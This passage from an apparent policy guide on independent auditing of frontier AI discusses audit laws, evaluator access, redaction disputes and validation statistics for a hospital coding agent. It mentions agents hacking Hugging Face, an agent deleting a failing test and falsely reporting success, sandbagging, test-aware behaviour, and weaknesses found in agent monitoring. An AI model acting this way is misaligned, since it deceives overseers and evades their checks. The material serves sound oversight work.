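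| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; register from 2029 | Nobody | Registered auditors | The same agency keeps the register | No set penalty for the company |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted May 2026 | Volunteers | Up to five approved bodies | Department of Consumer Protection | No set penalty; a verified company gains help in civil cases |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every six months | Licensed IVOs | Department of Commerce | Not yet law |
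| "Great American" draft | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Developers of frontier models, every six months | Licensed IVOs | CAISI | Not yet law |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, under the AI Act | Signatories with the most advanced models, as part of assessing a model | Qualified outside evaluators | Nobody | The company weighs it when deciding whether the risk is acceptable |

### Illinois and the yearly audit

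Illinois legislators passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records. California and New York have similar frontier AI laws, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The audit applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these companies to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines that risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks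 by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control.

The law Pritzker signed requires the auditor to report whether the developer substantially complied with its duties, explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. It does not require the auditor to test a model, so the audit is verification more than validation, and a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes the law more broadly, as providing for independent inspections of AI systems.

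The developer's own framework, which must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, can make the audit stricter. If the company writes that outsiders will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, the auditor can check whether they did. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from asking companies to document their processes to making them show that the processes work. This is an improvement on self-reporting, but its size depends largely on how demanding a process the company chooses to describe.

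No agency approves the auditor, but the act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could presumably qualify by hiring a few such people, probably from the same small pool that other employers use.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, though the act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would surely count, but a contract to promote the developer's products might not, and the act doesn't expressly ban the auditor from selling advice to the developer. The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must list the staff involved, any conflicts of interest they have, and how it manages those conflicts.

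Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. An unfavourable report carries no penalty by itself. But if it shows that the developer broke its own framework or failed to publish a required document, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit carries the same fines. Even for the smallest company subject to the audit, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so embarrassment may deter developers more than the fines do.

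The duties to have a framework and to have it audited both begin on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who starts work early that year will find little record of whether the company has followed its framework.

### California and the checkers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors as IVOs. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, staff, conflicts of interest and any dependence on the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the fee may not depend on the outcome.

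The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation over conflicts that impair independence, false statements, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity. Illinois, unlike California, has no way to discipline a bad validator.

But no company has to use one, and designation does not certify any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. An earlier version of the law, described in an analysis by the California State Assembly, would have created a state commission on AI standards and let auditors assess systems against an "advanced safety standard" as well as against the law, but the final text includes neither provision.

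A voluntary scheme appeals most to companies that expect to do well, so the vendor of a careless coding agent would stay out of it. A buyer can change this by requiring an outside assessment before it buys. Once California has designated its first IVOs, the hospital could ask for an assessment by one qualified in medical software, if any exists.

AB 1405 is stricter about who may do the work. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct certain AI audits without registering with the agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The rule covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it would probably not apply to pharmacists who check an agent's medication screens.

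Registered auditors must refuse work if any financial, business, employment or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. That wording is broader than Illinois's "financial interest" and seems more likely to cover an auditor that promotes its client's products. Auditors also may not review their own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for its subject.

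The rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could apply to the client days after signing the report.

Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards. Those standards are long established, but accountants wrote them mainly for financial work, and they may not cover an auditor who gets free computing power from a client. Complaints about accountants go to the state's Board of Accountancy. Other auditors who break the rules can lose their registration, but first get a chance to correct the problem.

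Registration could be expensive for small evaluators. The agency expected a 2025 version of the bill to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 registered auditors split $5 million a year equally, each would pay $100,000, which might drive out the specialists who are in short supply.

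The hospital could use these rules before 2029 by copying them into its contract with the validator. It could also copy the law's requirement that an audit report describe anything the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access, and restore the 12-month ban on jobs with the vendor.

### Smaller experiments in the states

Connecticut is testing verifiers before deciding whether to rely on them. In a pilot, the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). A policy institute will then evaluate the results and make recommendations. According to the General Assembly's official analysis, the pilot is part of SB 5, which the governor signed in May, but Kalkar and colleagues attribute it to HB 5222, another bill from that month. They also say that a verified company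 can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which gives companies a clearer reason to take part than California's law does.

If a company can use a favourable finding in court, a lenient verifier becomes more valuable to it, and the people it harmed may find it harder to win their cases. The state's checks on the five organisations will therefore matter more than they would in a scheme without legal benefits.

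Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would let the attorney general license IVOs that volunteer and revoke a licence if the holder loses its independence or its methods become obsolete.

### The federal proposals

Both proposals in Congress would go further than Illinois by requiring assessments twice a year from federally licensed checkers. Under the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, the Department of Commerce would license these checkers to verify that large developers are reducing catastrophic risks, and CAISI would develop the methods and standards. Under the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026", CAISI would do most of the licensing.

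That could give CAISI conflicting roles. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a body which licenses evaluators should not carry out evaluations, because it would be judging organisations that do the same work. CAISI tests models, so if it disagreed with an IVO about one, it would be both a rival expert and the office that could end the IVO's licence.

The "Great American" draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This is defensible while evaluators are scarce, since a nonprofit with a small budget could not survive one large claim over a flaw it had missed. But carelessness is much more common than misconduct, and the draft would remove one of the few ways to make careless evaluators pay for their mistakes. A cap on damages might keep small evaluators in business without excusing negligence.

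The draft would override some state laws on AI governance, possibly including the Illinois audit requirement. Illinois has already planned for a different kind of federal law. Its agency can designate a federal law as a substitute for the state's own if that law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. According to NPR, the act recommends outside evaluation but does not require it. Companies may sign the more specific Code of Practice to show how they comply. Its risk-modelling measure applies only to the most advanced models, as Jackson and colleagues note.

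Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to their own tests. They may skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and find no suitable evaluator, in which case they must account for the added uncertainty when they judge the risk. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could be important. The European Commission can fine companies that break the act, but an evaluator's unfavourable result has no automatic consequence.

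The voluntary Code calls for an outside test of the model itself, which the compulsory Illinois law does not. A regulator who wanted independent validation of frontier models would need to combine the Code's outside test with the legal force of the Illinois law.

### The pledges of September 2026

Companies made their own promises after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this, although NPR reported only that he was interested in such an arrangement. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture within days.

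The pledges could let evaluators learn much more about a company than they could from a week with an unreleased model, but each company still chooses its evaluator. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this. Kalkar and colleagues fear that embedding evaluators will make it normal for developers to decide what independent evaluation is for.

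On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. The accord extended the promise of outside checking to companies that had not joined the earlier pledges. But because it concerns practices, a company could apparently comply by having a consulting firm review its procedures, without any outside test of a model.

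The accord is voluntary, and the government licenses nobody under it. A company that disliked one evaluator's findings could hire another the following year. Kalkar and colleagues think endorsing self-regulation this way risks devaluing independent verification.

Illinois offers one way to make such a promise binding. If a large developer writes into its framework that embedded evaluators will examine each new model, then from 2028 its yearly auditor must check whether they did, and the state can seek a fine if they did not. The same rule gives cautious companies a reason to leave the promise out of their frameworks.

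## Access to the model and the company, and the right to publish

The pledges of September 2026 left open what outside evaluators could see inside an AI company and what they could publish. Both depend on private contracts, which Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating with evaluators in October. The hospital faces the same negotiation on a smaller scale. Its validator needs the vendor's permission to see the coding agent's instructions, its incident records and perhaps the underlying language model, and the vendor would probably prefer to keep some of these private.

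### What each level of technical access shows

At the lowest level, often called black-box access, a validator can only send the model questions and read its answers. This is enough for the 300-request test in the hospital's plan. Any failure found this way is good evidence, because a wrong unit on a screen is an error however the model produced it. Correct answers are weaker evidence, because the vendor may have supplied a different version from the one customers get, or the model may behave differently when a request looks like a test. The queries also usually run on the developer's computers, so the developer can read the test questions unless the contract forbids it.

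Access to a version of the model without safety filters also helps the validator a lot. If the filtered product refuses to help with a cyberattack but the unfiltered model gives working instructions, the protection depends on the filter, and the validator knows to spend its time trying to defeat it.

The next level adds the model's visible reasoning, the intermediate steps that many language models write out before they answer. Customers may see only a summary of these steps. Suppose the hospital's agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests pass. The reasoning may show whether it misread the code or deleted the test to get a clean result, and the second fault is more likely to recur elsewhere.

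But written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer, and training can make it less informative. If a developer penalises reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to leave it out while behaving as before. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes to study a developer's internal incidents together with whether its training may suppress evidence of worse behaviour. To judge a model's reasoning, evaluators need to know something about how the company trained the model.

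Validators with fine-tuning access can train the model further on their own examples, which helps them distinguish what the model can do from what it usually does. A model that refuses to write an attack on a hospital's network may comply after a little training on similar requests, and anyone who stole the weights could give it that training. Fine-tuning can also expose deliberate underperformance. If a few dozen worked examples raised a model's score from 20 to 80 per cent, it probably had most of the skill already. If fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability, the model may still have it.

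A validator with full access to the internals, or white-box access, can read the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. In the experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho, seeing one layer of activations was crucial for detecting lies by language models. Validators can also change the activations while the model runs. If they find a pattern that appears when the model recognises a test, they can suppress it and see whether the model then behaves worse.

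A validator with a copy of the weights can run queries that the developer never sees. It can also check that its copy matches the model in use by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files. But researchers can't yet interpret most of what happens inside a large model, so a search that finds no sign of deception inside it is weak evidence that the model is honest.

The hospital can check for wrong units using ordinary queries and the agent's reasoning. It would need someone to examine the model's internals only for a claim such as "the model never conceals a failed test", because the answers and the reasoning could both look normal even if the model were concealing a failure.

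### Documents, staff and training records

The validator needs access to the company, because testing a released model can't show what the company has left out of its public reports or how well its unreleased models perform.

A validator with access to internal documents can compare a company's public statements with its private ones. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of a 2025 report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR later read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that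 was occurring".

In interviews, staff can explain what the documents omit, such as why a team released an update before its tests had finished. They can also direct a validator to records it did not know to request. They may say much less if a manager is in the room or if they fear for their jobs.

Training records show how much computing power and data went into each model. A validator can use them to look for models the company never disclosed, or to check whether test questions got into the training data. If they did, a high score may reflect memorised answers instead of skill.

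The weakness of all three sources is that the company usually decides what to hand over. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face, and OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

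OpenAI may simply have been disorganised after an emergency, but if the investigators had kept to the original two days, they would have based their conclusions on a less complete record. The hospital's validator can reduce this risk by asking for an index of all the vendor's incidents and choosing which ones to read in full.

### AEF-1, and who controls the computers

AEF-1, the 2025 standard by Stosz and colleagues, sets minimum conditions for a credible evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators must at least be able to ask the model whatever they like, and should ideally see its internals. They must also explain clearly how they did the work, and they need enough time, enough computing power, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results.

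These conditions apply to a single evaluation. Even if all of them are met, a developer that dislikes the result could later withdraw the evaluator's access. Adan and colleagues therefore examine whether evaluators can obtain such conditions on their own terms and keep them.

One scheme separates two kinds of control over an evaluation. Design authority means deciding what to test, how to score it and what to write about it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. An evaluator has infrastructure authority only if nobody can withdraw those resources at will during the funded period. Under this scheme, a charitable grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own, while computing credits from a technology company count only in part.

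Adan and colleagues studied twelve African projects and found that evaluators with authority over design alone were at most partly independent. Some projects had even less say, and contributed only data, labour or limited design work to studies that outsiders controlled. The most independent group had authority over design and at least some control over the infrastructure, but lacked the resources to expand or continue the work.

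The study found a similar division of labour in three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes, where the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led a 2025 exercise on AI agents and its main tests. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, but there is no record of Kenya running a model.

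The main finding is partly true by definition. Adan and colleagues count evaluators as fully independent only if they can carry out hostile tests without risking their access, and can keep evaluating as new models appear. An evaluator whose provider can cut it off at any time can't meet that standard, however freely it works in the meantime. The definition is still reasonable, because even an unspoken threat to withdraw access can influence an evaluator. The sample is small and comes from published documents, which may not record everything the evaluators did.

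The hospital can give its validator both kinds of control cheaply by paying for the test runs itself and hosting the copied systems on its own machines. It can't do the same for the language model if only the developer can run it. In that case, the contract should guarantee the validator access until it has finished its work and answered any challenge to the results.

### The dispute over who controls publication

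Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". In mid-October, Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, and were still seeking it on 5 October. One of the two said that Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October.

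Both companies disputed part of this. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish. For new evaluators, it kept the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports but normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. But a contract that Reuters saw lets a company stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without its consent. If the contract defines "confidential" broadly enough, the company could block large parts of a report.

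The companies' main worry was that evaluators working inside one company could take its trade secrets to another. They have reason to take leaks seriously. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A company can also argue that some findings would help criminals. If the hospital's validator found a way to make the agent write to the live patient database, publishing the exact steps before the vendor had fixed the fault would endanger patients.

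These reasons justify withholding particular details, but not hiding that a fault exists or how serious it is. But the same facts may be both a trade secret and important evidence of risk, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. For example, a new training method could be both the company's most valuable secret and the reason its model has become harder to monitor.

Some of the safeguards under discussion could also weaken the evaluations. One would have company employees watch the embedded evaluators at work, which would make it harder for staff to speak frankly. Another would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would be a reasonable precaution for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would divide a small pool of experts among the companies and make the companies harder to compare.

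Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so. METR's reports support her. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote that its relations with companies affected how readily it contested redactions. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood stood by their findings but changed the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They also took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

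In September, evaluators set out minimum conditions in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. METR also proposed that such assessments examine whether a developer's models show signs of misbehaviour, whether its agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI speeds up the developer's research.

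### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access, which Reuters described as follows.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Investigations with a narrow scope | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions in public |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

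Six METR employees have access at the third tier. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require "narrowly defined redactions". METR can question a redaction publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden information.

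Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture (the way the networks are built) stay off limits. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, although customer data might contain the best evidence of harm. Excluding the architecture could matter more for METR's work. If a new architecture let models do more of their computation without writing out their reasoning, they would be harder to monitor, and an evaluator who knew nothing about the design might not understand why.

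SecureBio started in the first tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Requiring the company's approval to publish can prevent the release of dangerous biological details. But an evaluator that needs this approval lacks the control over results that AEF-1 requires, and the prospect of moving up a tier gives it a reason to please the company. A first-tier report may still be informative, but a buyer should not treat it as independent.

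METR's third-tier access also depends on Anthropic in the sense Adan and colleagues describe. The computers, records and models belong to Anthropic, and METR could not continue the work if Anthropic withdrew them. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, though, so it can't threaten the evaluators' salaries.

### What METR found about AI research at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. If AI makes a company much faster at improving its models, dangerous capabilities could appear sooner than the company or the public expects. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints METR's summary in German, and its main figures match those in the press reports.

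Anthropic showed METR its data on the stages of training and the computing power used in each, test scores for internal models, forecasts for future ones, and analyses of the speed-up. METR also interviewed staff. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

Since October 2025, the score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. This wider range also allows for doubts about the index itself, which mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check.

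Access to the company affected these findings in two ways. The data included three recent models that Anthropic had not released, whose training ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, and METR attributed its higher figure to the newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The difference is small, since 1.7 is well within METR's confidence interval. The data on computing power probably mattered more, because METR could use it to conclude with confidence that faster growth in the computing power used for training, the most obvious explanation, had not caused the speed-up.

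METR estimated instead that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI in research, although it considered this figure very uncertain. If the overall rate of progress doubled, and the contributions add together, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting researchers and not yet making major contributions by itself, though there were signs that this might soon change.

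In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. For example, if AI made 55 per cent of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the other 45 per cent unchanged, the whole would take 0.55/12 + 0.45, or about half the original time, so the company would be only about twice as fast.

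METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, that might stop further progress within a year. It found no significant ones but had little confidence in this result, because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. A shorter visit could have led to a different answer, which is another reason for evaluators to seek more time.

### Redacting most of the best evidence

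METR was free to publish its conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. According to uncutnews.ch, METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

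METR's judgement is harder to rely on because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. An outside statistician who might interpret the data differently can't examine it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions also covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check METR's least certain result either.

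Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That would increase the risk METR was studying. This argument is stronger than an ordinary claim of trade secrecy because it appeals to the public's interest as well as the company's. But a company could use it to hide almost anything about effective research, and outsiders can't judge whether each redaction was necessary.

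Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of its position under the policy. If Anthropic disagrees with Cotra, the public will have to choose between their views without seeing the evidence that might settle the question.

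A government institute with staff cleared to handle secrets could help by reading the full report and stating publicly whether the redacted evidence supported the conclusions, without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. The Illinois audit law does not provide for this, since the state receives the same redacted copy that the developer publishes.

The report shows that Anthropic let METR publish criticism, including the verdict on the August risk report. METR (2026) had also published a critical review of Anthropic's previous risk report in May. The main finding, that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, is a weaker test of METR's freedom to publish, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November and some investors might welcome the news.

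The report also does not test the terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October. McCandlish said the assessment had begun well before the scheme for embedded evaluators and was separate from it. The right to redact any non-public information is broader than the "narrowly defined redactions" in the new terms, so METR's next reports should show whether the new terms let METR publish more evidence.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

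Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR but gave no details, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said that "talking to METR was my job" and that he believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning.

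Balesni had also worked on the investigation. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. In a joint letter, the three warned that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly.

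OpenAI denied that it had fired the three researchers for raising safety concerns. It said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI said it keeps individual employment matters private, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

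An employee who works with evaluators can be at risk under either account. If OpenAI is right, people whose work involved sharing sensitive information with outsiders broke the rules for handling it, and if the researchers are right, the company punished them for doing what the investigation needed. A written list of who may speak to the evaluators and what they may share would make both situations less likely and give everyone something to consult in a dispute.

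Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. On 9 October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, was committed to embedding them, and would announce details within weeks. It did not name the assessors or give terms for access or publication. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents for misbehaviour, and had found several new weaknesses. The working relationship had therefore produced a critical public report since the dismissals, though the testing may have taken place earlier.

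### Terms to insist on

The hospital has more bargaining power before it buys the agent than afterwards, so it should make these terms a condition of the purchase. A frontier evaluator should ask for the same terms before it starts work.

- **Access.** The contract names the versions, tools and records the validator will see and anything that is off limits. The validator may publish both lists.
- **Time.** The clock starts when the promised access works in full, and missing records extend the deadline.
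- **Computing power.** The validator can repeat its tests and follow up surprises. The vendor can't read its test questions or withdraw its access because of a finding.
- **Staff.** The validator can interview employees without managers present. The vendor lists in writing who may speak and what they may share, and promises not to punish them for doing so.
- **Publication.** The vendor has a fixed period, such as the week METR allowed for its Frontier Risk Report, to correct errors and request redactions. It can't approve or reject the report.
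- **Redactions.** The vendor may remove only the kinds of information that the contract lists. The published report marks each redaction and states whether a conclusion depends on it, and the hospital receives the full version in confidence.
- **Early ending.** If the vendor stops the work, the validator may disclose that fact and publish what it has found so far.

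## Carrying out the validation and recognising when it has failed

Banks have the most settled procedure for validating a model. In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies divide the work into an assessment of the model's design, an analysis of its outcomes, and monitoring for as long as the bank uses it. The guidance excludes generative AI, but the agencies plan to request information about banks' use of it, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). These three parts are a good starting point for validating the hospital's coding agent, but each has to change.

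### What changes for a general-purpose model

| Part | A bank's model of loan defaults | The hospital's coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness of design | Examine the choice of data, the assumptions, the theory behind the formula and the developer's own tests | Examine how the developer trained the language model, which instructions and tools the vendor added, and what checks surround it |
| Analysis of outcomes | Compare predicted defaults with actual ones | Have pharmacists judge screens for which several designs could be right |
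| Continuing monitoring | Watch for changes in customers, products and markets | Watch for changes in the hospital's requests and software, and for new versions of the model |

Nobody wrote down the rules that a language model follows, so a validator can't check its design like a formula. When it is impractical to evaluate the theory behind a model, the bank supervisors allow validators to compare it with other models or use methods that help explain its outputs. The supervisors also expect banks to validate models they buy, even if the seller keeps the code and data secret. The bank should still learn how the seller designed and tested the model, and check the outcomes itself. The hospital is in the same position as these banks.

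Outcomes analysis changes most. A model that predicts loan defaults usually gives the same forecast each time for the same borrower, who eventually repays or doesn't. A coding agent may respond differently to the same request on different days, and several of its responses may be acceptable. The validator therefore needs written marking rules and needs to know roughly how much results vary from run to run.

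Let *p* be the chance that the agent handles a particular request correctly. If the validator tries *n* different requests *k* times each, the variance of the average score is

Var(*p*)/*n* + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/(*nk*).

The first term comes from differences between requests and the second from random variation between runs. Suppose the agent always succeeds on half the requests and succeeds 60 per cent of the time on the rest, for an average of 80 per cent. Trying 300 requests once each gives a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, while trying 100 requests three times each gives 2.8. New requests are therefore better than repeats for estimating the average.

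Repeats are still useful because they show which requests the agent handles unreliably. If the agent always gets a kind of request wrong, the hospital can stop sending it that kind. A kind it gets wrong four times in ten is easier to miss, but ten runs of one such request would almost certainly include a failure.

When monitoring a model, a validator can sometimes build on an earlier finding. METR had concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from AI agents copying themselves. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR therefore mainly checked whether it was only a small improvement. It found no important changes to the model's architecture, training incentives or capabilities. This approach is cheaper than starting again, but it depends on the earlier finding being right and on the developer disclosing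 what it changed.

### Reproducing old results and getting new ones

The validator should first rerun a sample of the vendor's own tests, choosing the sample itself, using the version named in the contract, and copying the vendor's settings as closely as possible. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its coding tool. Without such a guide, a low score might reflect a poor set-up instead of a poor model.

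Suppose the vendor claims that its agent succeeds on 95 per cent of requests, and the validator reruns 100 of them. If the claim is true, the validator would see nine or more failures about 6 per cent of the time, and 15 or more failures less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Nine failures would be a reason to compare settings with the vendor. Fifteen would mean that the vendor's figure almost certainly doesn't describe the agent as the validator is running it. If each result takes ten minutes to mark, the exercise takes one person about two days.

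Reproducing the vendor's score doesn't show that the agent would do as well on new work, because the test questions may have been in the model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called a widely used set of programming tasks "increasingly contaminated" for this reason.

The hospital can test the agent on its own new requests, which have never been published. If the agent scores 95 per cent on the vendor's requests and 80 per cent on the hospital's, it may have memorised some of the vendor's answers, or the hospital's work may be harder. The validator can check for memorisation by rewriting some of the vendor's requests with different names, drugs and numbers. A much lower score on the rewritten requests than on the originals would suggest that the agent had memorised answers.

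Writing 300 requests from scratch at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours. Collecting real ones involves almost no work but takes longer. A hospital whose staff make ten suitable requests a day would need a month.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

To test the claim that the agent can't reach the live patient database, the validator has to try as hard as a determined attacker would, giving the agent better instructions, more tools, more time and many attempts. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one success. A validator who tried only once would probably report that the agent couldn't do it.

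For its evaluation of Sol, METR obtained a version without the usual guardrails and could read the model's raw reasoning. In an earlier evaluation, METR used AI to search GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the search helped METR judge this unlikely and also uncovered many cases of cheating. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and the answers made it more confident that the results weren't misleading. A checklist takes little staff time, but it works only if the developer answers honestly.

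To test how well the agent handles routine requests, the validator should instead use the hospital's ordinary settings and wording. An expert's carefully worded instructions could make the agent look better than it would be with a tired nurse's one-line request. The validator should report these results separately from the attempts to reach the database.

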